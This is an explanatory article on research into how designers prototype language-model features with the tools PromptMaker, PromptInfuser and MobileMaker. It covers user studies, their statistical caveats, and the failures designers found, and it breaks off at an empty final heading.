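# Michael Terry and colleagues on how designers prototype AI features: PromptInfuser and MobileMaker

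## Why were AI features hard to prototype, and what did prompts change?

PromptInfuser and MobileMaker are tools for drafting apps with AI features. Both let a designer (here, anyone who creates a prototype) put a working language model into an early draft without asking an engineer to build anything. PromptInfuser is a plugin for Figma, a program for drawing interfaces, and MobileMaker runs drafts on a phone. Both tools came out of Google's People + AI Research group, which Michael Terry co-led. Carrie Cai headed the group's work on human-AI interaction, and Savvas Petridis was a research scientist there. Their research is about how people tell a large model what they want and check what it did. In the talk *Interactive Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI*, Terry connects this problem to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems produce the desired outcome without unwanted side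 effects.

### Drawings and stand-ins

A prototype is a rough version of an interactive system. Designers build one to test a hunch about a design and get reactions from users. They also learn by building it, because they notice problems and change their minds once they can see the design.

*PromptInfuser* (Petridis, Terry and Cai, 2023) describes a trade-off in a prototype's fidelity, meaning how finished it is. Low-fidelity prototypes, such as paper sketches and mockups, show what an application would look like but compute nothing. Anyone can make one quickly and throw it away, but because it can't really be used, a designer learns little from it about how the product would feel. A high-fidelity prototype does almost everything the product would do, but it takes time and skill to build and is then hard to change.

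Mockups work well enough for ordinary software because the designer already knows what the missing part would do. A mockup of a currency converter, for example, can show the right sum. But a designer mocking up an app that recommends holidays has to make up the recommendation, and will tend to make up a good one. Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, argue that the difficulty arises because designers are uncertain what an AI system can do and because its output can be complex, in some systems changing as the system adapts.

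Designers needed engineers to build a working AI feature. For *PromptMaker*, Jiang, Olson and colleagues (2022) interviewed designers and other professionals at Google about how they had worked until then. "As soon as you have to write code, the process slows down," one of them said. Another described learning what a model could do as a kind of interrogation of the people who had built or understood it. Some teams had no machine-learning engineers, so a designer had to find one elsewhere and persuade them to spend time on an unproven idea.

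To save development work, designers often use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI while a user tries the interface, according to *fAIlureNotes* (2023), a paper about a tool for probing image-recognition models. This lets designers watch someone use a product that does not exist yet. But the hidden person is usually competent in the way humans are, so the test doesn't show the mistakes that are characteristic of AI.

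Few wizards make mistakes on purpose. *Wizard of Errors* (Jansen and Colombo, 2022) cites a survey of human-robot interaction in which only 3.7% of Wizard of Oz studies included deliberate errors. Jansen and Colombo built a web interface for faking errors and gave it to ten industrial design students, all of whom had used machine learning in a project before. The students watched a video of someone cooking at a "smart" kitchen counter and played the image-recognition system, labelling twelve ingredients as they appeared. They had to aim for 50% accuracy in the first round and 70% in the second. For each ingredient they could pick the correct label or one of several kinds of error, including a similar item (flour for oats), an unrelated "wild" answer (carrots for oats) and no answer at all.

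The students mostly picked the similar item and hardly ever the wild one. One student found it weird to pretend not to recognise something they knew. The errors they simulated resembled a person's. They mislabelled coconut oil, which at least one of them had never used, 85% of the time, against an average of about 32% for the other ingredients. They also gave higher confidence scores to their correct answers, whereas a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong.

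Ten students and one video are limited evidence, and Jansen and Colombo present the results as preliminary. The mechanism is plausible, though, and open-ended text probably makes the problem worse. In the kitchen task, the researchers could choose from a table of wrong labels they had prepared, but someone improvising a chatbot's replies would have to invent the model's false statements on the spot.

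One earlier tool, ProtoAI, put real model outputs into the interface, but Petridis and colleagues point out that engineers still had to supply the model. Designers lacked a *medium-fidelity* prototype, in which the interface and a live AI function are both rough and quick to change.

### Programming by example

Prompts let designers make a working AI feature without training a model. A language model continues text, so after "I went to the" it might add something about a store and some apples. A prompt is text that someone gives the model to make it perform a task, written so that the most likely continuation is the answer. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with translation. Their prompt gives "how are you?" labelled as English and "comment allez-vous?" labelled as French, then does the same with "goodbye!" and "au revoir!". It ends with "hello!" labelled as English and a French label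 with nothing after it. The model will probably continue with "bonjour!", which makes the prompt a small translation engine.

The sample pairs are few-shot examples (one-shot if there is a single pair), and they show the model the content and format the designer wants. A zero-shot prompt has no examples and sets up the answer, for instance with an unfinished sentence such as "The translation of 'hello' into French is". To make this prompt reusable, the designer replaces "hello" with a placeholder, a named gap that the software fills with whatever the user types.

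PromptMaker, built by Jiang and colleagues, is an editor for such prompts. A designer writes the prompt as free text or as rows of examples, enters a test input and reads several candidate outputs. A slider sets the "temperature", which is how random the output is. The tool ran on a version of LaMDA, Google's 2021 conversational model, with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Much like OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, the model was good at continuing a pattern but unreliable at following instructions.

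Two groups of Google employees used prompts in this way. In March 2021, three front-end engineers who had been writing prompts for a creative-writing tool attended a one-hour workshop. In August, six designers, a content strategist and a program manager joined a three-week sprint. They spent the first week learning about language models and collecting ideas, and the next two building prototypes in PromptMaker. The researchers interviewed them at the start of the second week and the end of the third.

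Jiang and colleagues identify four benefits from the interviews. People who could not program could make AI functions themselves. Prototyping was also faster; one participant guessed "maybe four times as fast", and another had sketched an idea in 20 minutes that would otherwise have needed a long document. People got an early sense of what was possible. Finally, a working prompt gave designers and engineers a shared object to discuss, and gave designers some evidence that an idea was feasible before they took up an engineer's time.

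The third of these bears most on foreseeing failures, and one participant's attempts show how it came about. He first tried to build a classifier that would name the scientific method used in a passage, but the model could not do this reliably. He then tried a generator of word definitions, which turned out to be too easy. His third prompt invented new characters for a game. He found that the model could carry an idea over to new words well, but the new rules it wrote only reflected existing ones. By trying tasks that were too hard and too easy, he had formed a rough idea of what the model could do, which he could not have learned from a Wizard of Oz test.

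Participants also had four difficulties, and the first was turning a goal into a prompt. One participant wanted example sentences for vocabulary words. A prompt that began "The sentence that uses the word" worked, but the plain request "Use the word [word] in a sentence" did not. People had to think about how such text usually looks on the internet instead of making a request as they would to a colleague. This part of the study is now dated, because developers have since trained models to follow instructions and the plain request works.

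Finding examples was tedious too. Most participants made them up and were limited by what they could think of. One recruited a creative writer, and another added the best of the model's own outputs to the prompt.

Debugging was harder, because the model's output varied from run to run and people could not tell whether a difference came from a change in the prompt or from chance. Sometimes the model followed its examples too closely. One participant who had used descriptions of Seattle as examples could not stop it from writing about Seattle when the task was about another city.

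The last difficulty was judging whether a prompt was getting better. "I just kind of eyeball it," one person said. The more experienced prompt writers wanted a fixed set of test inputs to rerun after each change, a standard practice in machine learning that was new to most designers.

These findings come from interviews, with no comparison group and no measurement of speed or quality, so "four times as fast" is only one person's impression. The difficulties are better supported, since participants described specific prompts that had failed. Jiang and colleagues warn that an idea may still be workable after a prompt fails, because a better prompt or a specially trained model might succeed. They also warn that a prompt that works on a few inputs may fail with real users. A designer who tests only the inputs that come to mind can therefore become overconfident.

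Prompt tools of this kind soon became available to the public. Terry's research at Google led to MakerSuite, an environment for writing prompts that Google launched in May 2023.

### From the prompt editor into the mockup

PromptMaker did not cover the app's interface, so a designer had to write the prompt in one window, draw the app in another, and imagine how the two would fit together. Some participants asked for a way to plug their prompts into web apps or visual design tools, and Jiang and colleagues suggested a Figma plugin as future work.

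The first of two papers called *PromptInfuser* (April 2023) began with an exploratory study of how putting prompts into mockups might affect the way five designers prototype.

The researchers concluded that putting prompts inside mockups might help designers make functional prototypes faster, see earlier how a design will fit with the AI, and start user studies sooner. Their caution is justified, since the study involved only five people and the plugin came after it. Of the three possible benefits, seeing the fit earlier comes closest to foreseeing failures, because it may also show designers where the AI does not fit a screen.

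The researchers then built the plugin, with two ways for a prompt to act on a mockup:

- **Input-output.** Text from the mockup goes into the prompt, and the model's answer appears in the mockup. In an app that suggests clothes, for instance, a user could type in the weather and read a suggestion on the same screen.
- **Frame-change.** A frame in Figma is roughly one screen of the app. Here the prompt decides which frame comes next, depending on what the user has typed in ordinary language. In a travel app, say, a request for somewhere to sleep could open the hotel screen and a question about trains the timetable.

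A mistake in the first case puts bad text on the screen. In the second, it sends the user to the wrong place, so the designer has to think about what the app should do when the model misreads a request.

The paper reports only initial observations about the finished plugin. The researchers judged from these that the plugin could transform the design process by bringing interface work and AI work into one place.

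Later in 2023, Petridis and colleagues compared the new tool with designers' usual way of working, Figma plus a separate prompt editor, in a study of 14 professionals. In this *within-subjects* study, each designer used both, so a tendency to rate generously or harshly affected both scores alike. Half the designers would normally start with each, to keep practice from favouring one. Afterwards they rated both on eight questions, using seven-point scales. The ratings measure what designers felt a tool helped them do, not how many failures they found. If the tools did not differ at all, each question's test would still have a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference, and eight independent tests would have about a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. A p-value (the probability of a difference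 at least this large arising by chance alone) must therefore be below 0.00625 instead of 0.05, so a result of 0.007, which would be significant in a single test, does not count.

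## What did designers foresee when the prompt ran inside the mockup?

The plugin in that comparison was a fuller version of PromptInfuser, which Petridis and colleagues described in an October 2023 preprint and published at the Designing Interactive Systems conference in 2024. It could show different parts of one model answer in several places on a screen, and a user could run the prompt by pressing a button in the mockup. The researchers had developed these features with four professional designers who had already mocked up language-model apps. In an early version, the prompt ran in a pop-up window, but the designers asked for a button in the mockup because they wanted the prototype to feel like the real product.

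### How an infused prompt works

Petridis and colleagues explain the plugin through an imaginary designer, Sarah, who is mocking up a music-search app. In Figma she draws a search bar, a field for the decade, and two text fields for the result, one for an artist's name and one for a description. She then adds a PromptInfuser button marked "Go" and sets up the prompt behind it:

1. She writes a one-shot example. The request is "calm music to work to" from the "1970s", and the answer is "Brian Eno" with a short description. The example also sets the format of later answers.
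2. Below the example she starts a second request, but instead of typing the words she presses "Insert Input" and clicks the search bar and the decade field. Their contents appear in the prompt as pink blocks, which change whenever someone types in the mockup.
3. She enters two labels, "Artist:" and "Description:", and picks a text field for each. The model returns a single run of text containing both labels. The plugin puts whatever stands between them in the first field and everything after the second label in the other.
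4. She tests the prompt with "hip hop" and "1990s", gets A Tribe Called Quest, and assigns the prompt to the "Go" button.

Sarah later adds a second prompt that takes the first prompt's output, the artist field, as its input and produces three songs with their albums.

Petridis and colleagues call a prompt with such connections an *infused prompt*. Several text fields can feed one prompt, each filling its own placeholder, but a single field cannot fill two placeholders. The designers they consulted generally put different inputs, such as a query and a decade, in separate fields. The output must go either whole to one field or in pieces to several. Designers can connect only text elements, because limitations in Figma ruled out sliders, radio buttons and drop-down menus.

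The result is a medium-fidelity prototype. A designer can rewrite the prompt on the spot or attach it to a different part of the screen, much like swapping pieces of a paper sketch. Splitting the model's output at labels also needs no code, but it works only if the model follows the format of the example, which it often failed to do in the study.

### Two ways of working

The 14 designers worked at one large technology company and had between 5 and 30 years of experience. All had used Figma and written prompts before. After a 30-minute tutorial on the plugin, each designer spent 30 minutes mocking up one app with it and 30 minutes mocking up another in the baseline workflow. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the workflows and which app was paired with each.

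Both apps were search tools. In VacationSuggester, a user describes a holiday, such as "a place with great pizza", and gets two locations, each with a description and an activity. In RecipeFinder, the user enters something like "spicy, egg, tomato" and gets two dishes with descriptions and a related recipe. The designers had to imagine showing the mockup to colleagues and users the next day.

Designers in the baseline could also run their prompt on a live model in the editor as often as they liked. The only thing missing was the connection between the prompt and the mockup. The study therefore measures what that connection adds, which is a harder test than comparing the plugin with drawings alone.

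With PromptInfuser, all 14 designers began with a bare screen whose text fields held placeholders such as "[vacation suggestion]". They got a prompt running as soon as they could, tried different inputs, changed the prompt, the screen or both based on what appeared, and tested again.

In the baseline, 12 of the 14 designers drew the interface first and usually took it further than they did with the plugin. They filled it with content they wrote themselves and based the layout on that content. Then they moved to the prompt editor, tried various inputs there too, and pasted an answer they liked into the mockup. Most pasted the output of a single run, and the most careful designers used three. They changed little afterwards, apart from adjusting a text field when the answer did not fit. The two who started with the prompt called it the "riskier" part because they were less sure of getting useful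 output from the model than of drawing a good screen.

Prompts had therefore not solved the old problem of invented recommendations. Even with a working model in another window, designers still laid out the app around ideal content.

### Errors that a prompt editor hides

The designer whom Petridis and colleagues call P2 had set up RecipeFinder to return two dishes with descriptions. After trying a few inputs, P2 noticed that one description could be a sentence longer than the other, and that the lengths changed from run to run. Text that fitted its box in one run could overflow it in the next. P2 considered either choosing a font size and layout that could take answers of different lengths or writing a prompt that kept the answers short enough.

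P14 had a worse problem, because the model often returned three or four dishes even though the one-shot example contained two. The first text field then held the first dish, and the second held all the others. Designers also noticed when the model gave the same dish twice or left out the second one.

A prompt editor makes both kinds of error easy to overlook. P2's descriptions had the right content in the right order and were too long only for their box in the mockup, which the editor doesn't show. The extra dishes would have been visible in the editor, but P14 would have dealt with them without thinking: "I would just ignore it and copy and paste" the correct part. In the baseline, the designer moves the model's output into the mockup by hand and fixes it without noting the error. An infused mockup, like the finished product, has nobody to do this.

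Some problems concerned the quality of the output. P10 typed "Burritos" into VacationSuggester and got San Francisco, described as a renowned burrito and taco city. The description looked sparse in the large space P10 had set aside for it. P10 took more facts about the example city from Wikipedia and added them to the one-shot example. After that, the descriptions were longer and more informative.

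P12 made the most far-reaching change, because it altered what users had to enter. P12 tested RecipeFinder with ordinary inputs such as "asparagus, chicken" and then with odd ones, including "just like mom used to make" and "tastes like a memory". For the last, the model returned "a dish that tastes like a memory". While typing, P12 had also found it hard to think of ingredients and strange to put several in one box. P12 replaced the free text field with three inputs, two for ingredients and one for a flavour such as "savory", and rewrote the prompt to match.

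Designers found these real failures early, and most concern how an answer fits on a screen. None involves a false statement. When P11 entered "Mountain biking and beers", the model suggested Colorado and "the highest mountain biking trail in the country". P11 then wanted a picture, perhaps a carousel of them, and a link for renting bikes. These are useful design ideas, but Petridis and colleagues report no case of a designer checking whether such a claim was true. A false sentence of the right length still fits its box, so seeing it in the mockup gives a designer no particular reason to doubt it.

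### What the ratings add

In the interviews, 13 of the 14 designers preferred PromptInfuser. For communicating a product idea, the designers rated it 6.21 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.64 for the baseline. The results for all eight questions follow.

| The designer felt that the workflow helped with, or required | p-value | Below 0.00625? |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating a product idea | .002 | Yes |
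| Experiencing something close to the envisioned product | .002 | Yes |
| Making realistic mockups efficiently | .002 | Yes |
| Anticipating interface issues caused by AI output | .003 | Yes |
| Anticipating technical problems | .005 | Yes |
| Anticipating less typical situations or inputs | .007 | No |
| Understanding whether an idea is feasible | .11 | No |
| Mental effort | .207 | No |

All five significant differences favoured the plugin. The two differences about anticipating problems match what the designers did, since overflowing text is an interface issue and a third dish that breaks the split is a technical one.

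Petridis and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size and adds up the ranks on either side. For interface issues the smaller sum was 0, meaning that not one designer rated the baseline higher on that question. (The paper labels the figure Z, but a Z of 0 would mean no difference at all.)

A live model in the mockup made no significant difference to judging feasibility, probably because the baseline also had a live model. A designer can learn in a prompt editor whether a model can suggest recipes at all.

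The table says "No" for less typical inputs, but the p-value of .007 only just misses the Bonferroni threshold of .05/8, or .00625. *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling*, a statistical guide, notes that this correction becomes insensitive to meaningful effects as the number of comparisons grows, and that Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms with more power. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with .05/8, the next smallest with .05/7, and so on. Here .007 is the sixth smallest, and it falls below its threshold of .05/3, or about .0167. The five smaller values also pass. The finding is still unproven, because it would be bad practice to choose a less strict test after seeing the data, but the result is not evidence that the plugin doesn't help with unusual inputs.

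A larger weakness is that the ratings measure only how helpful designers thought the plugin was. The plugin may well have revealed more failures, and the individual cases suggest how, but the study doesn't report how many.

Ratings like these also tend to favour the newer tool. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that worked identically but were labelled "old" and "new". Up to 77% preferred the one marked "new". If each of the 14 designers had a 77% chance of choosing the newer tool whatever its merits, 13 or more of them would do so about 13% of the time, so the preference is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap in the ratings is harder to explain this way, because Ma and colleagues found that people rated their preferred chatbot at most 11.6% higher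 than the identical one, while the plugin's score for communicating an idea was about 34% above the baseline's.

The people who built PromptInfuser also ran the study, and the designers had taken a tutorial on the plugin beforehand, so they could easily have guessed which workflow the researchers hoped would do well. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how much this can matter in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*. They showed people in Bangalore the same video on two identical phones and said that one used the interviewer's new video player. Those with a preference were about 2.5 times as likely to choose the interviewer's phone. Among students at an elite science institute, who are probably a better comparison for professional designers, the ratio was between 1.7 and 2.3.

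These biases don't affect the failures themselves. For example, P14's extra dishes were on the screen whatever P14 thought of the tool. The cases are therefore better evidence than the averages. But the cases come from one session with two similar search apps, so they can't show whether designers would keep noticing such problems over weeks of ordinary work.

### Designing around one model

A designer who adjusts a screen to what a model does today may be designing around a weakness that will soon disappear. P1, a participant in the study, did not worry much about fitting the design to the model's outputs because P1 expected them to "get better quick over time". Because of this risk, Petridis and colleagues suggest that designers use PromptInfuser mainly to think about the problem and how users see it, and avoid changing an interface purely because of a temporary fault in the model.

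P12's redesign shows how to apply this advice, because P12 had two reasons for making it. The first was the nonsense dish, which was a fault of one model, and a better model might do something sensible with "tastes like a memory". The second was that P12 had found it hard to come up with ingredients, which a better model would not change. So separate fields might still be a good idea with a better model.

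Later developments have proved P1 right about format. In August 2024 OpenAI released a feature that forces a model's output to follow a schema, a structure defined by the developer. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that a new model with this feature followed complex schemas 100% of the time in its tests, against less than 40% for an older model without it. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, gives one use as letting an interface display the parts of an answer separately, which PromptInfuser did by cutting the output at labels. A schema with places for exactly two dishes would have prevented the third dish that P14 got.

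But a schema does not make the values correct. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, had 21 models extract facts from documents into a set structure. The models followed the structure almost perfectly, but even the best one got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was ordinary text. The marking was harsh, since "United States" scored zero where the expected answer was "American", and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Even so, the models were better at following the structure than at filling it in correctly, and an infused mockup does little to expose the errors, because a wrong value in the right field looks fine.

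P2's problem, varying length, has proved harder to fix, at least in small models. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for summaries of between 100 and 400 words. One, Qwen3-8B, missed the target by about 61 words on average. Giving it a running word count at the end of each sentence cut the error to about 21 words. Larger models may do better, but a layout that copes with text of different lengths would be a sensible, low-effort precaution with any model.

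P1's optimism also overlooks that a particular prompt can perform worse on a better model. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe this happening in their company's search tool, which turns questions into database queries. Their prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model they had written them for, but passed 98% on the newer GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on the newer GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned the wrong format or added messages that the software could not read. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and no longer inferred what the prompts left out. After Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts with explicit rules, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

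Developers can't avoid such changes by staying with the old model, because providers shut old models down. According to trackers cited in Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026), a model's usual life has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Kim estimates from code changes on GitHub that developers made 82% of their moves away from retired models after the shutdown date. Not all of those apps had broken, since some were no longer in active use. Only 4.5% of the changes mentioned a set of tests for the new model's behaviour.

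The risk of designing around one model is therefore broader than P1's version of it. When the model changes, some limits the designer worked around will vanish, along with some behaviour the designer relied on. An infused mockup is a reasonable way to find out which, provided the designer keeps the inputs that once caused trouble and reruns them on the new model. Rechecking the overflowing descriptions and the extra dishes would take a few minutes each at most.

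### Two jobs at once

Some designers found it tiring to switch constantly between the interface and the prompt. P2 felt unable to focus on either, because the interface needed to be right while the prompt still wasn't working. P1 felt freer in the separate editor, where there was nothing to connect, and thought of Figma as the place for designing the experience. Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between the two workflows, but with 14 people, this is weak evidence that they were equally demanding.

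Part of the strain came from the connections. When a designer wanted a different kind of input, as P12 did, they had to redraw the fields, restructure the one-shot example and connect everything again. Petridis and colleagues would like designers to only have to select a prompt and the fields it should use, but they expect that to be hard to build because the software would have to work out which parts of the prompt are inputs.

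Many participants asked to try out a prompt in the editor before importing it into the mockup. Petridis and colleagues similarly propose that designers develop the prompt and the interface separately until each is "good enough", and only then combine them. A prompt might be good enough when it gives adequate results on a few varied inputs, and an interface when it has a first wireframe with a path through the app. Designers who wait too long to combine the two may become attached to a screen that needs output the model cannot produce.

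The study did not test this order of work, but it looks worthwhile. Designers would work much as they did in the baseline, but finish by connecting the prompt to the mockup instead of pasting in its best answer. The errors that P2 and P14 noticed appeared only once the model's output reached the mockup, so a designer who connects the two a little later should still catch them, as long as there is time left to change the layout.

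Many of the designers also envisioned testing infused mockups with users. An ordinary Figma prototype does not let people type text, so a test user can only click through the path the designer has prepared. With a live prompt, designers could see what people enter and how they react to the answers. In this study, only the designers who had made the mockups typed anything into them.

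## What did testers discover when the prototype ran on a phone?

MobileMaker puts a working prototype on other people's phones. *In Situ AI Prototyping* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool and a study in which 16 testers tried prototypes and gave feedback. They used the prototypes in situ, meaning in the kind of place where someone would use the product, rather than at a desk.

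By 2024 many language models could take pictures as well as text, so designers could base an app idea on whatever was in front of a phone's camera. Getting the idea running on a phone was still slow. One of the four professional designers who advised the researchers said that combining the AI and the interface in a working prototype could "take weeks if not months" and needed engineers.

### How a prototype is put together

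A designer builds a MobileMaker app from ready-made parts called widgets:

- Input widgets collect what the user provides, which can be typed text, a choice from a menu, a photo taken on the spot or an uploaded file.
- Action widgets, such as a "run" button or a timer, send the input to the model.
- Output widgets show the model's answer as text or as a generated picture.

Each output widget has its own prompt, with instructions, few-shot examples and "principles", which are rules for the answer such as "Names should be short". The prompt also names the input widgets it needs, and MobileMaker fills in the user's text or photo when the app runs. MobileMaker apps are simpler than some that PromptInfuser allowed, because they have one screen and a prompt can't use another prompt's answer. Sarah's music app would not have worked, since it looked up songs for an artist the model had just suggested.

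MobileMaker stores the whole prototype as one file in JSON, a common format for structured text. The file lists each widget's type, label and prompt. MobileMaker draws the app from this list, either in a phone-shaped preview on a computer or full-screen on a phone.

Because the prototype is text, a language model can write it. A designer can type an idea, such as "a feature that generates a music playlist from a photo the user takes". MobileMaker adds the idea to the end of a few-shot prompt containing three other ideas, each with its finished JSON file, and the model writes the file for the new idea.

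### Changing the app by asking

Testers can change a prototype in the same way, by typing what they want, which is called *natural-language revision*. One worked example in MobileMaker's own prompts starts with an outfit app called "Style Me!", which takes a photo of the user's closet and suggests what to wear. Someone then asks it to "allow users to also input today's weather and their preferred style".

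1. A model classifies the request. It either changes the app's structure, by adding, editing or removing widgets, or changes only the principles in a prompt. This request needs new input fields, so it is structural. "Make sure the output is a bulleted list" would be a change to the principles.
2. For a structural change, the model receives the request and the current JSON file and writes a new file for the whole app. Here it adds two text fields, and two lines in the prompt that pass their contents to the model. It keeps the existing principle that an outfit must include a top, bottom, shoes and accessories.
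3. MobileMaker shows a short summary of what changed. The tester can switch between the old and new versions before accepting the revision.

A request about the principles takes fewer steps. The model adds, rewrites or deletes a single rule. For example, if a story app has a rule that stories must be one paragraph long and someone asks for at least two, the model replaces that rule and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

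The other worked example for structural changes is faulty as printed in the paper's appendix. In it, a user of a furniture app asks to see a picture of the new furniture in the room. The revised file adds the picture, but it also renames the app "Home Decor and Travel" and describes it as recommending hotels. The summary lists travel dates as a new input, but the file has no such input. PromptMaker's users found that models can follow their examples too closely, so this example could lead the model to make changes nobody asked for and write summaries that don't match the changes.

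Petridis and colleagues report that revision worked best when a tester asked for one clear change, such as "give me 5 songs instead of 10". When a request contained several changes, revision sometimes missed part of it. One tester wrote "I want three photos to be considered together", hoping for video ideas that drew on all three, but got a separate idea for each photo. The researchers occasionally had to step in and help, so the study doesn't show that testers could have managed alone. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) describes how typed revision has since become an ordinary way to work on prototypes, with tools such as Figma Make, Bolt and Replit.

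A designer shares a MobileMaker app by sending a link. Each time someone runs the app, the tool saves the input, the model's answer and any feedback. A tester who has revised the app can send the new version back. The designer then receives the tester's typed request, the revised JSON file, and the last input the tester tried on the revised version, along with the model's answer. When the designer opens the revision, it runs in the preview with the tester's photo and the model's answer already in place, so the designer can see what the tester saw and then try other inputs.

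### One app on a phone, one at a desk

The 16 testers worked at one large technology company and included designers, product managers, software engineers and user researchers. The research team did not seek out any particular profession because the apps were meant for a general audience. Two of the designers who had advised on MobileMaker came up with the apps. Img2Playlist makes a playlist from a photo, and Img2VideoIdeas uses a photo to suggest videos the user could make.

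Each tester tried one app on a phone and the other in the baseline, for 25 minutes each. The researchers balanced the order and which app was used in which condition. With the phone, testers walked around taking photos and could revise the app. In the baseline, they clicked through a Figma mockup with the same interface, then searched for images online and ran the app's prompt on them in Google AI Studio, a prompt editor. They could change the prompt there, but not the interface.

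Afterwards, testers rated both experiences on five seven-point scales. They enjoyed giving feedback more with the phone (6.12 on average, against 4.75) and found it a more authentic experience of the app (5.88 against 3.31). They also rated the phone higher for how easily feedback came to them, how well they could communicate the changes they wanted, and how actionable they thought their feedback was, but these three differences were not statistically significant.

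The result for enjoyment is borderline, because Petridis and colleagues report a p-value of .01 and the Bonferroni threshold for five questions is also .01 (.05/5). If the p-value is uncorrected, the unrounded figure could fall on either side of the threshold. The result for authenticity is much firmer, since no tester rated the baseline higher. It is also unsurprising, because the phone app worked as a whole, while the baseline was split between a mockup that computed nothing and an editor that didn't resemble the app. Neither rating measures whether the feedback was better, so the individual cases matter more.

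### Problems that image search hid

Photos taken on the move were messier than pictures from the internet. Testers took them at odd angles, with several objects or writing in the frame. One photographed a distant, off-centre cherry blossom with other objects in view, and was surprised to get a general playlist about New York. A Wizard of Oz test might well have missed this problem, because a person playing the AI could have guessed why someone would photograph a blossom.

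The cherry blossom is an *edge case*, an unusual input that shows where a system's behaviour breaks down or becomes unclear. Edge cases can also reveal what a system can do. Another tester photographed a dog's picture on a desk, which had the name "Brandy" written along one side, to see whether the model would notice the name. The first song on the playlist was "Brandy (You're a Fine Girl)".

Other photos showed that nobody had quite decided what the app should do. A tester photographed a carton of milk, hoping for music with a "coffee shop vibe", and got songs with titles related to milk, such as Prince's "Cream". Matching songs to the object in the photo is reasonable, but this tester wanted them to match a mood, so the designer has to choose one approach or let the user choose.

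Testers sometimes knew things that their photos didn't show. One took a picture of two coworkers playing a relaxed game of pool after lunch, and the model called the scene "competitive". The tester said that having seen what happened before and after the photo made them more critical of the result. Another tester, who was indoors, wished the model could take account of the rain outside the window.

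Testers also found that some ideas worked but did not suit a phone. One tester had Img2VideoIdeas write a full script for every video idea. After trying a few photos, the tester found this "overwhelming and too much text" for someone on the go, and thought that at a desk they would probably have asked for the feature without noticing the problem. The app also tended to suggest long how-to and history videos, while one phone tester expected short, TikTok-style clips. A tester who used the same app at a desk said the setting may have led them to assume it was for people who make long videos.

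Image search made most of these problems hard to find. A tester has to describe the picture they want, and the search engine returns one strongly linked to those words, so its subject is usually obvious to the model too. One tester searched for "John Legend", chose an album cover and expected songs from that album, which is mostly what the app produced. "There's no randomness, and randomness is useful," the tester said. Someone who finds a picture of a pool game online also doesn't know whether the players were relaxed, so "competitive" would have seemed accurate.

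The designers in the PromptInfuser study had to invent unusual inputs themselves, which may partly explain why Petridis and colleagues found no significant difference in anticipating less typical inputs. When testers use a camera, some unusual inputs come from their surroundings. But the MobileMaker paper doesn't count the problems found on a phone and at a desk, so the claim that testers found fewer at a desk is based on the researchers' interpretation of the sessions.

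Most of these discoveries would probably still be useful after a change of model, more so than P14's extra dishes in the PromptInfuser study. A better model might well pick out the cherry blossom, but someone would still have to decide what a playlist should match, a single photo would still not show what happened before it was taken, and a long script would still be unpleasant to read while walking.

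### Was it the place?

Unlike in the baseline, testers in the phone sessions were out and about, had an app that worked as a whole, and could revise it. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes, though the cases suggest that they did not all matter equally. The dog picture was on a nearby desk, and a tester could photograph a milk carton in any office kitchen, so a camera may have been enough for those discoveries. The pool game discovery depended on the tester being in the room. The discovery about the overlong script required a phone and a revision that the tester could try. Giving some testers MobileMaker without the revision feature, and asking others to use the full version at their desks, would have helped separate these effects.

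Researchers have long disputed whether testing in the field is worth the trouble. In 2004 Jesper Kjeldskov, Mikael Skov and colleagues compared lab and field tests of a mobile system and found that the field tests added little. Kjeldskov and Skov (2014) review the following ten years of debate in *Was it Worth the Hassle?*. In *Effectiveness of embodied evaluation of mobile applications*, Nogueira, Gomes and colleagues (2023) write that field studies are closer to real use, but researchers have less control over them and the results may be harder to generalise. Field testing is probably more worthwhile for an app like Img2Playlist than for most mobile software, because the surroundings are the app's input as well as a source of distraction.

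The testers mostly stayed in or next to their office buildings, with a researcher present, so they could not easily try the app in coffee shops or on commutes, where people might want a playlist. They came across hairspray and blank walls more readily than the typical scenes the app was meant for. Testing this way is good for finding edge cases, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the app would disappoint someone in normal use.

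### The pull towards small changes

Revising an app let testers find out whether they wanted what they had asked for, as with the video script, and led to further discoveries. Because playlists matched a photo too literally, one tester added a menu to choose between the "vibe" and the "object". The menu helped, but it also showed that the model had trouble judging a vibe from one image. The tester with the cherry blossom added a text box for naming the object that mattered. After using it for a while, this tester preferred to start from text and began to question whether the app should start from a photo at all.

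The same feature seems to have narrowed what testers asked for. Many felt restricted to changes that MobileMaker could make, and they tended to suggest things they could try immediately, such as another menu or text box. In the baseline, they often had bolder ideas. One tester suggested building Img2VideoIdeas into existing social media platforms and having it also write captions for video posts. Petridis and colleagues conclude that mockups may be more useful early on, when designers are looking for ideas, and MobileMaker later, when they are refining an app.

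That division may be too simple, since the text box was a small revision that ended in doubts about the whole concept. The narrowing is still a concern, because testers also tended to improve one version step by step and could miss a quite different app that would have suited them better. The researchers suggest making prototypes look more like sketches and offering several versions of each revision. A simpler precaution would be to ask testers what they would like before showing them the revision feature, while they don't yet know what the tool can do.

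### What designers can do with a revision

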